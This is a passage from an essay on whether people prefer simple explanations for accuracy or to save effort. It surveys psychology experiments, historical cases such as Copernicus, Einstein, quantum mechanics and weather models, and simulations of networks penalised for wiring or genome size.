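Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested this prediction in *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* by comparing explanations that cite one cause with explanations that cite two, as in Lombrozo's disease task. Across two studies, 766 people judged which of two explanations was more likely, some with the goal of being accurate and others with the goal of being efficient. Participants either received the probabilities of the causes or had to infer them from what they already knew, and they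 reported which information they had relied on.

People relied on simplicity more when they were trying to be accurate than when they were trying to be efficient. They mostly combined it with the probabilities instead of using it to avoid them. Those who used simplicity also judged more accurately but took longer. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if simplicity were a shortcut for saving effort.

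This is the most direct evidence that the preference is not just a way to save effort, but it depends partly on what people said they had relied on. Kool's card players avoided the hard deck without noticing that it was harder, and someone could likewise be drawn to an easy explanation without knowing why. The link with slower and better judgements is also only a correlation. Careful people may think longer, consider simplicity among other things and get more answers right, without simplicity being the reason. Nobody had to use the chosen explanation afterwards, so the studies don't test how much effort an explanation takes to use.

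Earlier experiments by the same researchers suggest that people use simplicity as a substitute for calculation. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 people to rate one-disease and two-disease explanations from 0 to 100, either for how probable they were or for how satisfying. The single disease scored about 36 points higher. Participants also estimated how common the diseases were and how likely each explanation made the symptoms. These estimates favoured the single disease too, but accounted for only part of its lead, leaving about 27 points unexplained.

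Another 233 people received those figures instead of estimating them. Simplicity had a smaller direct effect on how probable they judged the explanations to be, presumably because they had less need to use it as a substitute for the calculation. Its effect on how satisfying they found the explanations hardly changed.

So people rely on simplicity more when a probability is hard to work out, but also when they are trying harder to get it right. Both results make sense if considering simplicity takes more thought than going by first impressions but less than a full calculation. Someone in a hurry may compare only the most prominent numbers, while someone who wants to be right but can't calculate the probability may also consider how many things would have to go wrong at once. On this account, simplicity saves effort only compared with a calculation that most people would never attempt.

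Simplicity's effect on satisfaction is harder to attribute to accuracy. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo mention that simple explanations may be easier to process and therefore more pleasing, or easier to remember and pass on. In either case, effort would have some influence on which explanations people like, even if it has less on which they believe.

### Purple flies

Sehl, Friedman and Denison (2024) attribute the preference to a different kind of efficiency. In seven preregistered experiments (summarised in Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*), 2,820 participants read about a simple and a complex way of producing an outcome. One group judged which was the more appealing explanation of why the outcome had happened, and another judged which was the more appealing way to make it happen.

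In *BRAIN LESSONS*, a column for trial lawyers, Rost quotes some of the questions. Gozo flies are usually gray but turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion. Participants had to say either why a certain fly was purple or how they would turn one purple. Given no statistics, they preferred the simple option in both cases, so Sehl and colleagues propose that the preference for simple explanations comes from a general preference for reaching goals efficiently.

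That is weaker support than it sounds for the view that people prefer simplicity because it saves effort. By efficiency, Sehl and colleagues mean using or naming fewer causes. Feeding a fly one mineral instead of two saves laboratory work but may save no thinking, since both answers about the fly are easy to think through. An explanation with fewer causes can even be harder to think through. A single chemical can have effects that take a supercomputer to predict, while two light switches that must both be on are easy to understand.

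According to Rost, participants also became more likely to choose the complex option, both as an explanation and as a method, when it was much more reliable than the simple one. In another question, the molecule ancon turns Tulver rocks purple 90% of the time, bancon makes them rough 90% of the time, and cancon does both 65% of the time. If ancon and bancon work independently, using them together produces both effects 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Choosing the pair doesn't prove that participants multiplied the probabilities, since noticing that 90 is more than 65 leads to the same choice.

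If Sehl and colleagues are right, the human preference for simple explanations may have come indirectly from a penalty on physical work. Gathering two plants takes more walking than gathering one, and walking uses far more energy than thinking. People whose ancestors benefited from saving physical effort might have come to like explanations with few steps. This would leave open whether people penalise computation.

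### Endress's case for ease of processing

The psychologist Ansgar Endress makes the strongest case that the preference is about ease. Endress argues first that formal simplicity is a poor guide to what people find easy. We see at a glance that a figure is symmetrical, but take longer to notice that a figure consists of one shape and a copy moved to the right, even though producing a mirror image requires every operation that copying does, plus a reversal. People also find long division hard and rotating an object in the mind easy, although the rotation takes a computer much more processing.

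Even a single operation can be easy in one setting and nearly impossible in another. Animals quickly learn to connect a taste with feeling sick, or a light with pain, but they struggle to connect a taste with pain or a light with feeling sick. All four associations link two events, so they are equally simple in form. But food often causes sickness and rarely causes pain, and evolution seems to have prepared animals accordingly.

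Patterns of repetition are a more striking case. Seven-month-old babies who have heard made-up words like "ledidi" and "wijeje" treat "bapopo" as more familiar than "babapo" because its last two syllables also repeat. Adults can learn such patterns in sequences of animals and clothes. But when they hear triplets of two nouns and a verb, such as "town, leg, choose", they can't tell whether a new triplet follows the pattern, even though they know which words are nouns. Endress and a colleague concluded that people lack the means to learn this pattern because no human language uses it.

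A defender of simplicity can reply that the brain has its own language, in which a repeated syllable has a short description and a repeated noun doesn't. Endress would partly agree, since he wants measures of complexity based on the mental operations people have. But we mostly learn what those operations are by seeing what people find easy. If we count a pattern as short because people find it easy, then "people prefer short explanations" means the same as "people prefer easy explanations", and no experiment can distinguish the two.

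Endress's second argument is that where people do prefer simpler explanations, these are also easier to process. One of his examples is an experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, in which people classified spotted animals as "velmos" or "zorgits". Participants learned that velmos had three possible spot counts and that zorgits had one, four or a hundred possible spot counts, depending on the participant's group. The more possible counts zorgits had, the less often people answered "zorgit". Endress suggests that people reject what they find hard to picture, such as a distribution with a hundred possible values.

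However, probability predicts the same behaviour, so a perfect calculator with unlimited memory would also say "zorgit" less often as the number of spots a zorgit can have becomes more variable. If all the allowed numbers are equally common, an animal whose spots fit both species is three times as likely to occur among zorgits as among velmos when zorgits always have that number. The odds favour velmos by 4 to 3 when zorgits have four possible numbers, and by about 33 to 1 when they have a hundred.

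Endress explains people's answers in Lombrozo's disease task by chunking, which means storing several things in memory as one. Babies can't keep track of four identical objects, but they can when someone calls two of them "dax" and the other two "blickets". The name of a disease might join two symptoms in the same way, as "depression" could for insomnia and a poor appetite. This would explain why people accept an additional cause if it leaves fewer causes unexplained. Endress adds that people judge a statement less likely to be true when the text is hard to read, so ease can affect belief as well as comfort.

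Chunking is a plausible mechanism, but Endress offers it as a possible reading of experiments that weren't designed to test it. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* provides better evidence for his side, because an easier description of the pair removed the bias towards one cause. Endress's own claim is broader because it allows no exceptions, so one clear case of people preferring a simple explanation that was harder to think with would refute it. The slower judgements in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's accuracy studies come close to such a case, but the studies measured how long people took to choose, not how hard the chosen explanation was to use.

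Ease of processing can't be all that people want from an explanation. Endress points out that people believe conspiracy theories with many auxiliary assumptions, and that non-experts like a bad psychological explanation better when it includes irrelevant neuroscience. Neither the extra assumptions nor the neuroscience makes an explanation easier to follow.

### A model that needs only probability

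The view at the other extreme is that people prefer simple explanations because such explanations are more likely to be true. In *Simplicity and Probability in Human Judgment*, Brooke-Wilson, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that probability alone can produce one form of this preference, the preference for fewer unexplained causes reported in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*.

In the case of the depressed patient, suppose that one person in twenty is depressed and that depression always causes both insomnia and a poor appetite. Suppose also that each of these symptoms arises for other reasons in one person in ten. The explanation that begins with depression has a probability of 1/20, while the explanation with two separate troubles has a probability of 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100. Depression adds a third cause, but the explanation is still five times as likely because it doesn't require two unrelated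 troubles to occur together. Someone who followed only the probabilities would therefore seem to be counting unexplained causes.

If this is the source of the preference, it has nothing to do with saving effort, and the second half of step 2 still holds. But Pacer and Lombrozo's participants favoured explanations with fewer unexplained causes somewhat more than the frequencies they had seen could justify. To explain this by probability alone, we have to assume that they brought in outside expectations, for example that separate problems rarely occur together. That is reasonable, but so is the assumption that they found a connected story easier to remember.

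Choices alone don't show very well whether people prefer simple explanations because they are more accurate or because they save effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, express the value of an explanation as a sum of terms that include its fit to the facts and its simplicity. Simplicity is part of the prior, so it adds the same amount whatever the data are. A fixed dislike of effort would also add a constant. Lombrozo found that students favoured an explanation with one disease over one with two as if it had started out four times as likely, a preference of 2 bits. That preference could have reflected a belief about how diseases occur, a dislike of the effort of thinking about two diseases, or some of each. Wojtowicz and DeDeo themselves write that people may also prefer a simple explanation because it takes fewer mental resources to apply and leads to fewer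 mistakes.

### Short against cheap

An experiment could test whether the preference serves accuracy or saves effort by making the shorter explanation harder to use. For example, the rules for working out the day of the week for any date fit on an index card, but applying them to a date thirty years ago takes some arithmetic. A shelf of old calendars contains far more information, but looking up the day takes a few seconds. Most people would use the calendars, and most would probably still say that the rules better explain why that date was a Tuesday. If so, they prefer the shorter explanation even though they use the method that takes less effort. But this is only a guess about what people would say, and very few experiments have tried anything like it.

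Language learning shows why accuracy and saving effort so often go together. Endress describes a program by Brent and Cartwright that finds words in speech by looking for the shortest total description. For the string "thedogbitesthedog", storing each letter separately takes 9 dictionary entries, 9 letters to fill them and 17 symbols to spell out the sentence, or 35 units in all. Storing the whole string as one word takes 1 + 17 + 1 = 19. Storing "thedog" and "bites" takes 2 + 11 + 3 = 16, the lowest total. The shortest description divides the string at sensible places and leaves a listener with only three pieces to process. Brent and Cartwright claimed only that the information is there for babies to use, not that babies work this way.

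*Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (2018) comes closest to a direct test. It measures complexity as the length of the shortest program that generates a sequence of actions. For example, a robot might have to water ten flower beds in a row, two of which are already wet. The program "step forward and water, ten times" is short but wastes two waterings. A program that skips the wet beds needs more instructions but fewer actions. According to the title, program length mattered more to people than the number of actions.

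This result counts against the idea that people always want the fewest steps carried out in the world, so it is in tension with the purple flies result. It is weaker evidence about whether people want to save mental effort. The two unnecessary waterings take up the robot's time, but the short program is easier for the person to write and remember, and the paper notes that structured representations of this kind reduce the demands on working memory. Someone who cared only about saving mental effort could well have chosen the short program too.

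*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) argues that people divide a task into smaller goals partly to reduce the computation needed for planning. For example, a traveller who faces ten junctions with three roads at each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes to consider. If the traveller first plans a way to a bridge halfway and then a way on from there, each half has only 3^5 = 243 routes, or 486 altogether. If people choose subgoals for this reason, the effort of planning affects how they represent a problem. That goes against a general version of step 2, but a plan isn't an explanation, and a good subgoal makes the plan both shorter to describe and quicker to find.

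A fairer test would give people two rules that predict equally well, a short one that is slow to apply by hand and a long one that is quick, and ask which is the better explanation. Half of the participants would know that they had to make a hundred predictions with the rule they chose, and the other half would make none. If the first group chose the long rule more often, but both groups rated the short one as the better explanation, the result would support the second half of step 2, which currently lacks support. If expecting to make the predictions also changed which rule people rated as the better explanation, the effort of using a rule would be part of what they mean by a good explanation.

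## Historical cases: simple theories and cheap calculations in science

Scientists often face a choice much like the one in that experiment. They want to explain the planets or the atom, but they also need numbers by a certain date, and the theory that is shortest to state may be slow to calculate with. If they accept the shorter theory anyway, that is evidence for step 2. Historical cases are harder to interpret than experiments, though, because rival theories seldom predict equally well, and a scientist who picks the more accurate one may care about neither length nor speed.

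### Ptolemy, Copernicus and the tables

In the second century Ptolemy described the Sun, Moon and planets as moving in circles around a motionless Earth, and in 1543 Copernicus put the Sun in the middle instead. If we count only the circles that determine positions along the zodiac, Ptolemy's system has 15 and Copernicus's has 18. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calls it a myth that Ptolemy's followers kept adding circles until they had eighty and that Copernicus needed only thirty-four. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard tables since the thirteenth century, and found that they gave each outer planet a single epicycle, a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one, just as Ptolemy had.

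Although Copernicus used more circles than Ptolemy, he did simplify astronomy by leaving fewer coincidences unexplained, much as a diagnosis of depression explains both insomnia and a poor appetite. In Ptolemy's system, every planet has one motion that keeps exact step with the Sun, and Ptolemy had to specify this separately for each planet. Unruh (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, explains that these matching motions disappear once the Sun is at the centre, because they all come from the Earth's yearly motion. Putting the Sun at the centre also fixes the planets' relative distances. In Ptolemy's model of Mars, the epicycle's radius is about 0.66 of the larger circle's, but the model doesn't fix the size of either circle. If the epicycle is the Earth's orbit, Mars must be 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

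Copernicus added the extra small circles to replace the equant, a device he disliked. In Ptolemy's system, each planet moved at a steady rate as seen from the equant, a point away from the circle's centre. Unruh points out that the equant is a good approximation to the elliptical orbits that Kepler later discovered, and that Copernicus would have had the simpler system on every count if he had kept it.

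Neither layout required much less calculation than the other. To find Mars in the sky, Ptolemy adds an arrow for the large circle to an arrow for the epicycle. Copernicus adds an arrow from the Earth to the Sun and another from the Sun to Mars, and these are the same two arrows. Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* notes that, because of this equivalence, moving the Sun to the centre does not by itself make predictions more accurate.

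This complicates Endress's main historical example of scientists keeping a complex theory because it made calculation easier. Endress quotes Russo, who gave two reasons why epicycles were efficient. Astronomers could become more precise by adding more of them, and circles suited people who calculated with ruler and compass. But astronomers around 1500 weren't adding epicycles. Copernicus also used circles, so the second reason doesn't explain why other astronomers kept the Earth at the center. They had a better reason to do so, because nobody could see the stars shift as they should if the Earth moved.

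Ptolemy chose between two models of the Sun's motion that made identical predictions, one using an epicycle and the other a single off-centre circle. Gardner, in *Realism and Instrumentalism in Pre-Newtonian Astronomy*, quotes him as choosing the circle because it was simpler and needed one movement instead of two. But one movement also takes less calculation than two, so, as with the disease experiments, we can't tell whether the preference was for a simpler theory or for less calculation.

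Astronomers relied on tables for their daily work. Copernicus printed some, but they were clumsy, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Reinhold, Erasmus* (2008). Reinhold, a professor at Wittenberg, spent years making them easier to use, and his Prutenic Tables of 1551 quickly became the most widely used in astronomy. Their introduction praised Copernicus but left out the moving Earth. Linda Hall Library's *Erasmus Reinhold* describes Reinhold as not believing in a Sun-centred universe but welcoming any hypothesis that made models easier to use. The theologian Andreas Osiander recommended much the same attitude in an unauthorised preface to Copernicus's own book. He presented the theory as a basis for convenient calculation and not a claim about the physical world, according to the Museum of the History of Science's *24. Erasmus Reinhold, Prutenicæ tabulæ coelestium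 motuum (Tubingen, 1551)*.

Accuracy may also have helped the new tables. Gingerich found that the worst errors were about the same before and after Copernicus, nearly 5 degrees for Mars. But Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* examined the notebooks of Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the century, who compared both sets of predictions with his observations. Copernicus was closer in 116 of 148 comparisons for the longitudes of the three outer planets. Ptolemy was closer in 54 of 73 for the Sun, and in 84 of 132 for the outer planets' latitudes. The article concludes that astronomers had a purely observational reason to adopt Copernicus's theory. The comparisons do support using his tables for the outer planets' longitudes, but Tycho, who made them, never accepted that the Earth moves.

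Kepler's ellipses are a better example of what Endress has in mind. One ellipse replaced several circles and predicted the planet's position far better. But Kepler's rule for a planet's speed gives no direct formula for its position on a given date, so the astronomer has to guess the position and correct the guess until the error is small enough. In the 1650s the English astronomer Seth Ward kept the ellipse but had the planet move at a constant angular speed around the ellipse's empty focus, much as Ptolemy's planets had moved around the equant. His method gives the position directly, and for Mars the result differs from Kepler's by at most about an eighth of a degree.

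### Newton and Einstein

In Newton's theory of gravity, two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Einstein's general relativity of 1915 replaced this force with the curvature of space and time. Its central equation fits on one line, but each symbol stands for a good deal of mathematics, and the line expands into ten linked equations. Newton's theory has an exact solution for two bodies orbiting each other, which students learn in their first year or two. General relativity has no exact solution for this problem, and simulating the collision of two black holes can take a supercomputer weeks.

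Newton's theory of gravity is probably shorter than Einstein's and certainly takes less computation, but physicists accept Einstein's because it is more accurate. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity gives the right figure without any adjustment. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall had proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which also makes Mercury's orbit turn by the right amount. Hall's law was nearly as short as Newton's and just as easy to use, but astronomers dropped it because it did not fit the motion of the Moon.

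Engineers still plan most spaceflights with Newton's theory and add small corrections where they need them. The case supports the claim that scientists accept theories that require a lot of calculation, but not the claim that they favour short ones. If general relativity is simpler in some sense, it is because the theory is less flexible. Hall could adjust the exponent in Newton's law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit, whereas Einstein had nothing to adjust.

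### Quantum mechanics and its approximations

The laws of quantum mechanics are compact, but describing the state of a system can take an enormous list of numbers. A particle with two possible states, such as an electron whose spin points up or down, takes two numbers to describe. Each additional particle doubles the total, because every combination of states has its own number. Ten particles take 1,024 numbers, and fifty take 2^50, or about 10^15, which would fill 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Three hundred particles would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

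Physicists accept quantum mechanics but often calculate with approximations to it. A common one treats each electron as if it moved in the average field of all the others. This works well for many materials but fails when the electrons' states depend strongly on one another. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) gives the example of the Fermi-Hubbard model, a deliberately simplified model of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at relatively high temperatures. Even this model is so hard to calculate with in two dimensions that physicists have studied it for decades.

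In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses quantum mechanics to argue against speed priors. Physicists know many ways to get nearly the same results much faster, so a speed prior would favour a universe that takes such shortcuts, and there is no evidence that ours does. Measurement might seem to be such a shortcut, because it appears to leave only one of the many possible outcomes. Hubinger answers that on Hugh Everett's interpretation, every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so this apparent collapse is part of a much larger calculation. Many physicists reject that interpretation, but the argument about shortcuts doesn't depend on it.

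Hubinger counters that this may be true only of fundamental physics, since a speed prior could still suit people and other things that selection has made efficient. Foragers mostly had to predict such things, so natural selection would have done little to favour people who accept the kind of theory that suits atoms, which is short to state but slow to compute.

### A prediction about quantum computers

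Schmidhuber treated the speed prior as a claim about physics. If something is computing our universe with limited resources, histories that take a lot of computation are unlikely. He inferred that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, must follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program could generate. In a talk published by Serious Science, he also predicted that large-scale quantum computation would not work well. A quantum computer is useful because it can do work that would take an ordinary computer exponentially many steps.

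The prediction looked safer when quantum computers were small and unreliable. The main obstacle was error, which engineers now reduce by spreading the information in one "logical" qubit (a two-state unit) over several physical ones. In November 2026, *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reported a failure rate of one in 200,000 on Quantinuum's Helios processor. A few days later, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) described a universal fault-tolerant computation on the same machine. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a calculation on 70 logical qubits that no supercomputer could check in a reasonable time. Writing out the full state of 70 qubits takes about a million times as many numbers as for 50.

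Some projects are less advanced. Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran two well-known algorithms on error-corrected qubits. Their largest trial of one of the algorithms used 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones. The companies said they had not established fault tolerance for the whole computation, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026).

These results count against Schmidhuber, though they don't quite refute him. He never said at how many qubits the machines should start to fail, so a success at 70 shows only that any limit is higher. And if a shortcut in nature led to a wrong answer in a calculation that no supercomputer can repeat, nobody could compare it with the right one. Confidence in the answer has to come from the error correction and from smaller problems that ordinary computers can still solve.

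For step 2, what physicists expected matters as much as what happened. Physicists mostly trusted quantum mechanics even where it requires the most computation, which is where someone who discounted theories for being slow to compute would have trusted it least. Governments also paid for quantum computers. In *Scalable Logical Qubits*, Ivezic (2026) discusses the rules of a $215 million quantum computing contest set up by the US Department of Energy. People argue about when a logical qubit is good enough to build on, but few expect the theory to fail because it takes too much calculation.

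### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is no longer like the other cases, where the method that needed less computation was usually less accurate than the theory it replaced. The physics consists of a handful of equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture. A traditional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and solves the equations for every box, a few minutes of weather at a time. A network trained on decades of past weather instead predicts how the atmosphere tends to change over, say, six hours, and repeats that step to forecast further ahead. It takes many millions of numbers to describe the network, but it runs very quickly.

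The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began using a neural network in its regular service in February 2025. According to the Centre, the network uses about a thousandth of the energy of the physical model for each forecast and outperforms it on many measures, by up to 20%. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own network in December 2025, which uses 0.3% of the computing power of its main physical model. The first version predicted the paths of tropical storms better than the physical model at longer range, but predicted their strength less accurately.

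Meteorologists still explain storms by pressure, heat and moisture. The forecasting network gives quick predictions but doesn't explain the weather. This is the closest case in science to a long, fast rule that predicts as well as a short, slow one, and people still regard the short rule as the explanation.

The match is imperfect. Meteorologists could prefer the equations because they apply more widely, including on Mars and in a much warmer climate, where a network trained on the Earth's recent weather might fail. The networks also depend on the physics. They learned largely from records of past weather that scientists reconstructed with a physical model, and the European one starts from an estimate of today's atmosphere that such a model helps produce.

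### Accepting a theory and calculating with it

| Case | Shorter to state | Cheaper to calculate with | What scientists accept | What they calculate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy and Copernicus | Copernicus in layout, Ptolemy in circles | About equal | Mostly a central Earth at first, later a central Sun | Copernican tables, widely from 1551 |
| Newton and Einstein | Probably Newton | Newton | Einstein | Mostly Newton |
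| Quantum laws and approximations | Quantum laws | Approximations | Quantum laws | Approximations |
| Weather equations and trained networks | Equations | Networks | Equations | Both |

The last two columns differ in every row, at least for a while. Scientists seem to judge the theories they believe and the methods they calculate with by different standards, and the amount of computation required mostly affects their choice of method. The second half of step 2 predicts this. The table gives less support to the first half, that scientists favour short theories. Einstein's theory won because it was accurate, and Copernicus's was shorter only by some ways of counting.

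The distinction between predicting accurately and describing reality is much older than modern physics. Gardner describes how most astronomers between Ptolemy and Copernicus thought that planetary theory should give the right angles in the sky but need not describe the real orbits. The twelfth-century philosopher Averroes complained that the astronomy of his day "fits calculation but does not agree with what is", and wanted a theory that did both. In the thirteenth century, Bernardus de Virduno argued that Ptolemy's principles had to be true because the predictions had always come out right.

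A theory can require slow calculations without inconveniencing most of the people who accept it, if someone does those calculations in advance. Reinhold spent years on his tables, but afterwards anyone could look up a number and do a short sum. Almanac-makers then used the tables to list planetary positions for decades ahead, which left their readers with almost nothing to calculate. A neural network that forecasts weather is similar, since most of its computation happens in training, before anyone asks for a forecast.

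### Changing one's mind less often

Simplicity can also save effort other than computing steps. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) asks which strategy gets a scientist to the truth with the fewest false answers and changes of mind. His example is fitting a curve to measurements that slowly become more precise. At first the points are compatible with a flat line. Later measurements may reveal a slight tilt, and then a slight bend, but only if they exist.

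A scientist who always names the simplest curve that fits will change his mind twice if the truth is bent, from "flat" to "tilted" to "bent". A rival who starts with "bent" may be lucky, but if no tilt or bend shows up for long enough, she has to switch to "flat", because otherwise she would never reach the truth if the line really were flat. If the tilt and then the bend appear after that, she will have changed her mind three times.

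Kelly proved that this holds generally. Among strategies that eventually reach the truth, the efficient ones are exactly those that only ever pick the simplest theory that fits and keep it as long as it remains the simplest. A strategy is efficient if, for each number of effects still to be discovered, no other strategy has a better worst case. Kelly (2004) compares the rule to directions that send a driver a few blocks the wrong way to reach the freeway. The simplest theory may be false, but starting from it keeps the route to the truth short. *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, which Kelly later wrote with Mayo-Wilson, extends the result to strategies that involve chance.

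Kelly's guarantee covers only worst cases. He shows that the simple strategy is sure to need fewer changes of mind on average only if the simple answer starts with a probability of at least one half, and he wanted to avoid assumptions of that sort. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* calls the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" in these theorems less than compelling, though probably fixable.

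The theorem is about the number of errors and retractions, not the time needed to work out each prediction. A physicist could follow Kelly's advice with a theory whose predictions each take a supercomputer a month. The theorem still gives a mind under time pressure a reason to prefer simple theories, even if they are slow to use, because each change of theory means redoing whatever was built on the old one. Selection for reaching the truth quickly could therefore have produced the preference in step 2. Kelly himself is wary of appeals to evolution. He doubts that pressures on our ancestors could have made simplicity a reliable guide to questions they never met, unless one already assumes that simple generalisations hold.

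### Whether science reflects natural selection at all

Roughly twenty generations separate Copernicus from the present, far too few for natural selection to have built the standards of modern science. Gingerich thinks a Copernicus appeared in the sixteenth century, and not in the fourteenth or the tenth, for reasons outside astronomy. Printing had a lot to do with it. As a student, Copernicus could own a printed copy of the Alfonsine Tables and write in the margins, and a printed edition later kept his own ideas from being lost.

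Babylonian astronomers predicted new moons and eclipses, for the calendar and for omens of state, by adding and subtracting quantities that rose and fell between fixed limits. Gardner notes that no surviving tablet links these procedures to a theory of how the heavens are arranged, and as far as anyone can tell, the astronomers had no such theory. If a taste for short theories were a strong part of human nature, we might expect it to show up in the work of people who tracked the Moon this carefully. However, the theories may have existed and not survived.

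Scientists' preference for simplicity could also come from how ideas spread. Endress suggests that theories which are easier to learn get passed on more often, so a community can end up valuing simplicity even if its members did not favour it at first. He also cites the view that simplicity mainly helps scientists remember many facts together. The physicist Ernst Mach similarly defined the physical sciences as "sense experience economically arranged", which Krakauer, in *The Unstable Foundations of Simplicity*, reads as a statement about compression. Historians have suggested, more cynically, that scientists may invoke simplicity to justify choices they have already made.

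A defender of the four steps can answer that evolved minds built science, and that children in the museum experiment who had never heard of Copernicus also preferred a one-chip explanation to a two-chip one. This supports an evolved preference for few causes much more than an evolved willingness to accept theories that are very hard to calculate with, which none of the experiments on children or students tested. That willingness may depend on paper, printed tables, computers and other people who do the sums. A forager trying to explain a brother's illness before the band leaves in the morning has to remember the explanation and do all the reasoning without these aids.

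## Simulations: what cost penalties do to evolved and trained networks

Nobody can rerun human evolution without the penalty on slow or energy-hungry brains to see whether people would still prefer simple explanations. Researchers can run a similar experiment on simulated networks by evolving or training one group with a penalty and another without it, then comparing the results.

The ideal simulation for testing step 3 would produce networks that themselves search for rules. It would penalize one group of networks for every computing step and leave the other group unpenalized. If both groups settled on rules that were equally slow to use, the penalty on time would not have made the networks' own search favor faster rules. Most simulations of this kind instead penalize networks for their parts or for the length of their description, so they test step 3 only indirectly.

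### Networks that pay for their connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input. Certain patterns on the left or right half counted as objects, and the network had to detect whether both halves contained one. Each run began with random networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Networks that classified more of the 256 possible images correctly tended to have more offspring, which were copies with random changes. Selection depended only on accuracy in half of the runs, and in the other half it also favoured networks with less wiring, measured by the summed squared length of their connections. The wiring penalty affected selection only a quarter of the time, because performance was considered more important.

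In 50 runs with a penalty for wiring and 50 without, the penalized networks were much more modular, with clusters that had many connections inside and few between them. The median score on a standard measure of modularity was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The left and right pixels fed into separate clusters in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The penalized networks were also slightly more accurate, perhaps because they had fewer connections to get right.

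The networks penalized for their connections also adapted faster. When the task changed from requiring an object on both sides to requiring one on either side, they needed a median of 3 generations to master it, while the unpenalized networks needed 65. For the opposite change, the medians were 12 and about 222. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that a connection penalty also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, and that the hierarchy independently speeds up adaptation.

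Selection for accuracy alone doesn't produce modular networks, because tangled ones can be just as accurate. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them wasn't enough either. The networks became modular only when selection penalized connections.

A penalty can therefore produce a useful trait that nobody selected for, and the human taste for simple explanations could be a by-product of this kind. But these networks adapted only through evolution and did not learn or search for anything during their lifetimes. The penalty also did not reduce the number of serial steps, since a signal always passed through the same four sets of connections. It simplified the networks' structure, which is different from making them prefer simple answers.

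Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) applied a similar penalty to networks of genes in *How evolution learns to generalise*. In their model, genes turn each other up or down until an embryo's initial pattern of gene activity becomes an adult form. They picture the adult as an insect with four features, such as antennae and front wings, each with two useful versions. This gives eight forms if we leave out exact opposites. Selection rewarded only three of them, switching from one to another every 20,000 generations. The researchers then let random embryos develop and recorded which adult forms they produced.

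Without a penalty, evolution at first made development better at producing all eight forms in the family, but later made it better at the three rewarded forms and worse at the rest. Penalising the number of links between genes prevented this, and development produced all eight forms. Penalising the strength of the links, or adding random variation to the environment, helped less. A penalty setting of 0.22 worked perfectly, but 0.4 was too high and the population learned nothing useful.

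In this case, penalising links favoured a shorter rule. "The features vary independently" is shorter than a list of the combinations seen so far. But Kouvaris and colleagues had built their insects out of independent features, so a network with few links was the right answer. They expect sparse links to help most in environments like this, where the parts are largely independent.

### A small genome for a large network

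Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, penalized description length more directly. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label and trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to predict the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels. In each cycle, they trained the large network for a while, fitted the genome to its connections, and rebuilt the large network from the genome, losing whatever the genome couldn't express.

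In the test on handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the genome had 1,973, about 322 times fewer. A network built from this genome recognised 94% of new digits before any further training. An ordinary network began at about 10%, which is chance, and reached 98% after training. A network built from a genome of only 613 numbers recognised 79% at the start.

The short description saves storage but does not reduce running time. Once the genome has rebuilt the large network, all 636,010 numbers are back, and reading a digit takes as much computation as before.

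It also did little to change how the networks learned. On a set of colour photographs, networks built from a genome 92 times smaller started with 76% correct, then improved at the same rate as ordinary networks that had reached that level by training. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had chosen gradient descent as the learning rule for both groups. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that future versions could let the learning rule evolve together with the wiring. Until someone does that, the method can't show whether a limit on the genome affects the standards of the learner it builds.

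The genome did sometimes affect what the networks carried over to a new task. The researchers trained a network on photographs, then transferred only its first layer to a new network that had to read house numbers. The new network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data when the layer came from the genome, and 4.8 when it was copied directly. But a genome trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed later training on pictures of clothes, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits.

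The most suggestive result comes from a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for moving forward quickly. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide on the cheetah's back. Networks built from a genome 4.9 times smaller ran normally from the first attempt and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. Perhaps normal running takes fewer numbers to specify than sliding. If so, the limit on the genome favoured a simpler solution, but Shuvaev and colleagues didn't measure how complex the movements were.

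### Simple functions without a penalty

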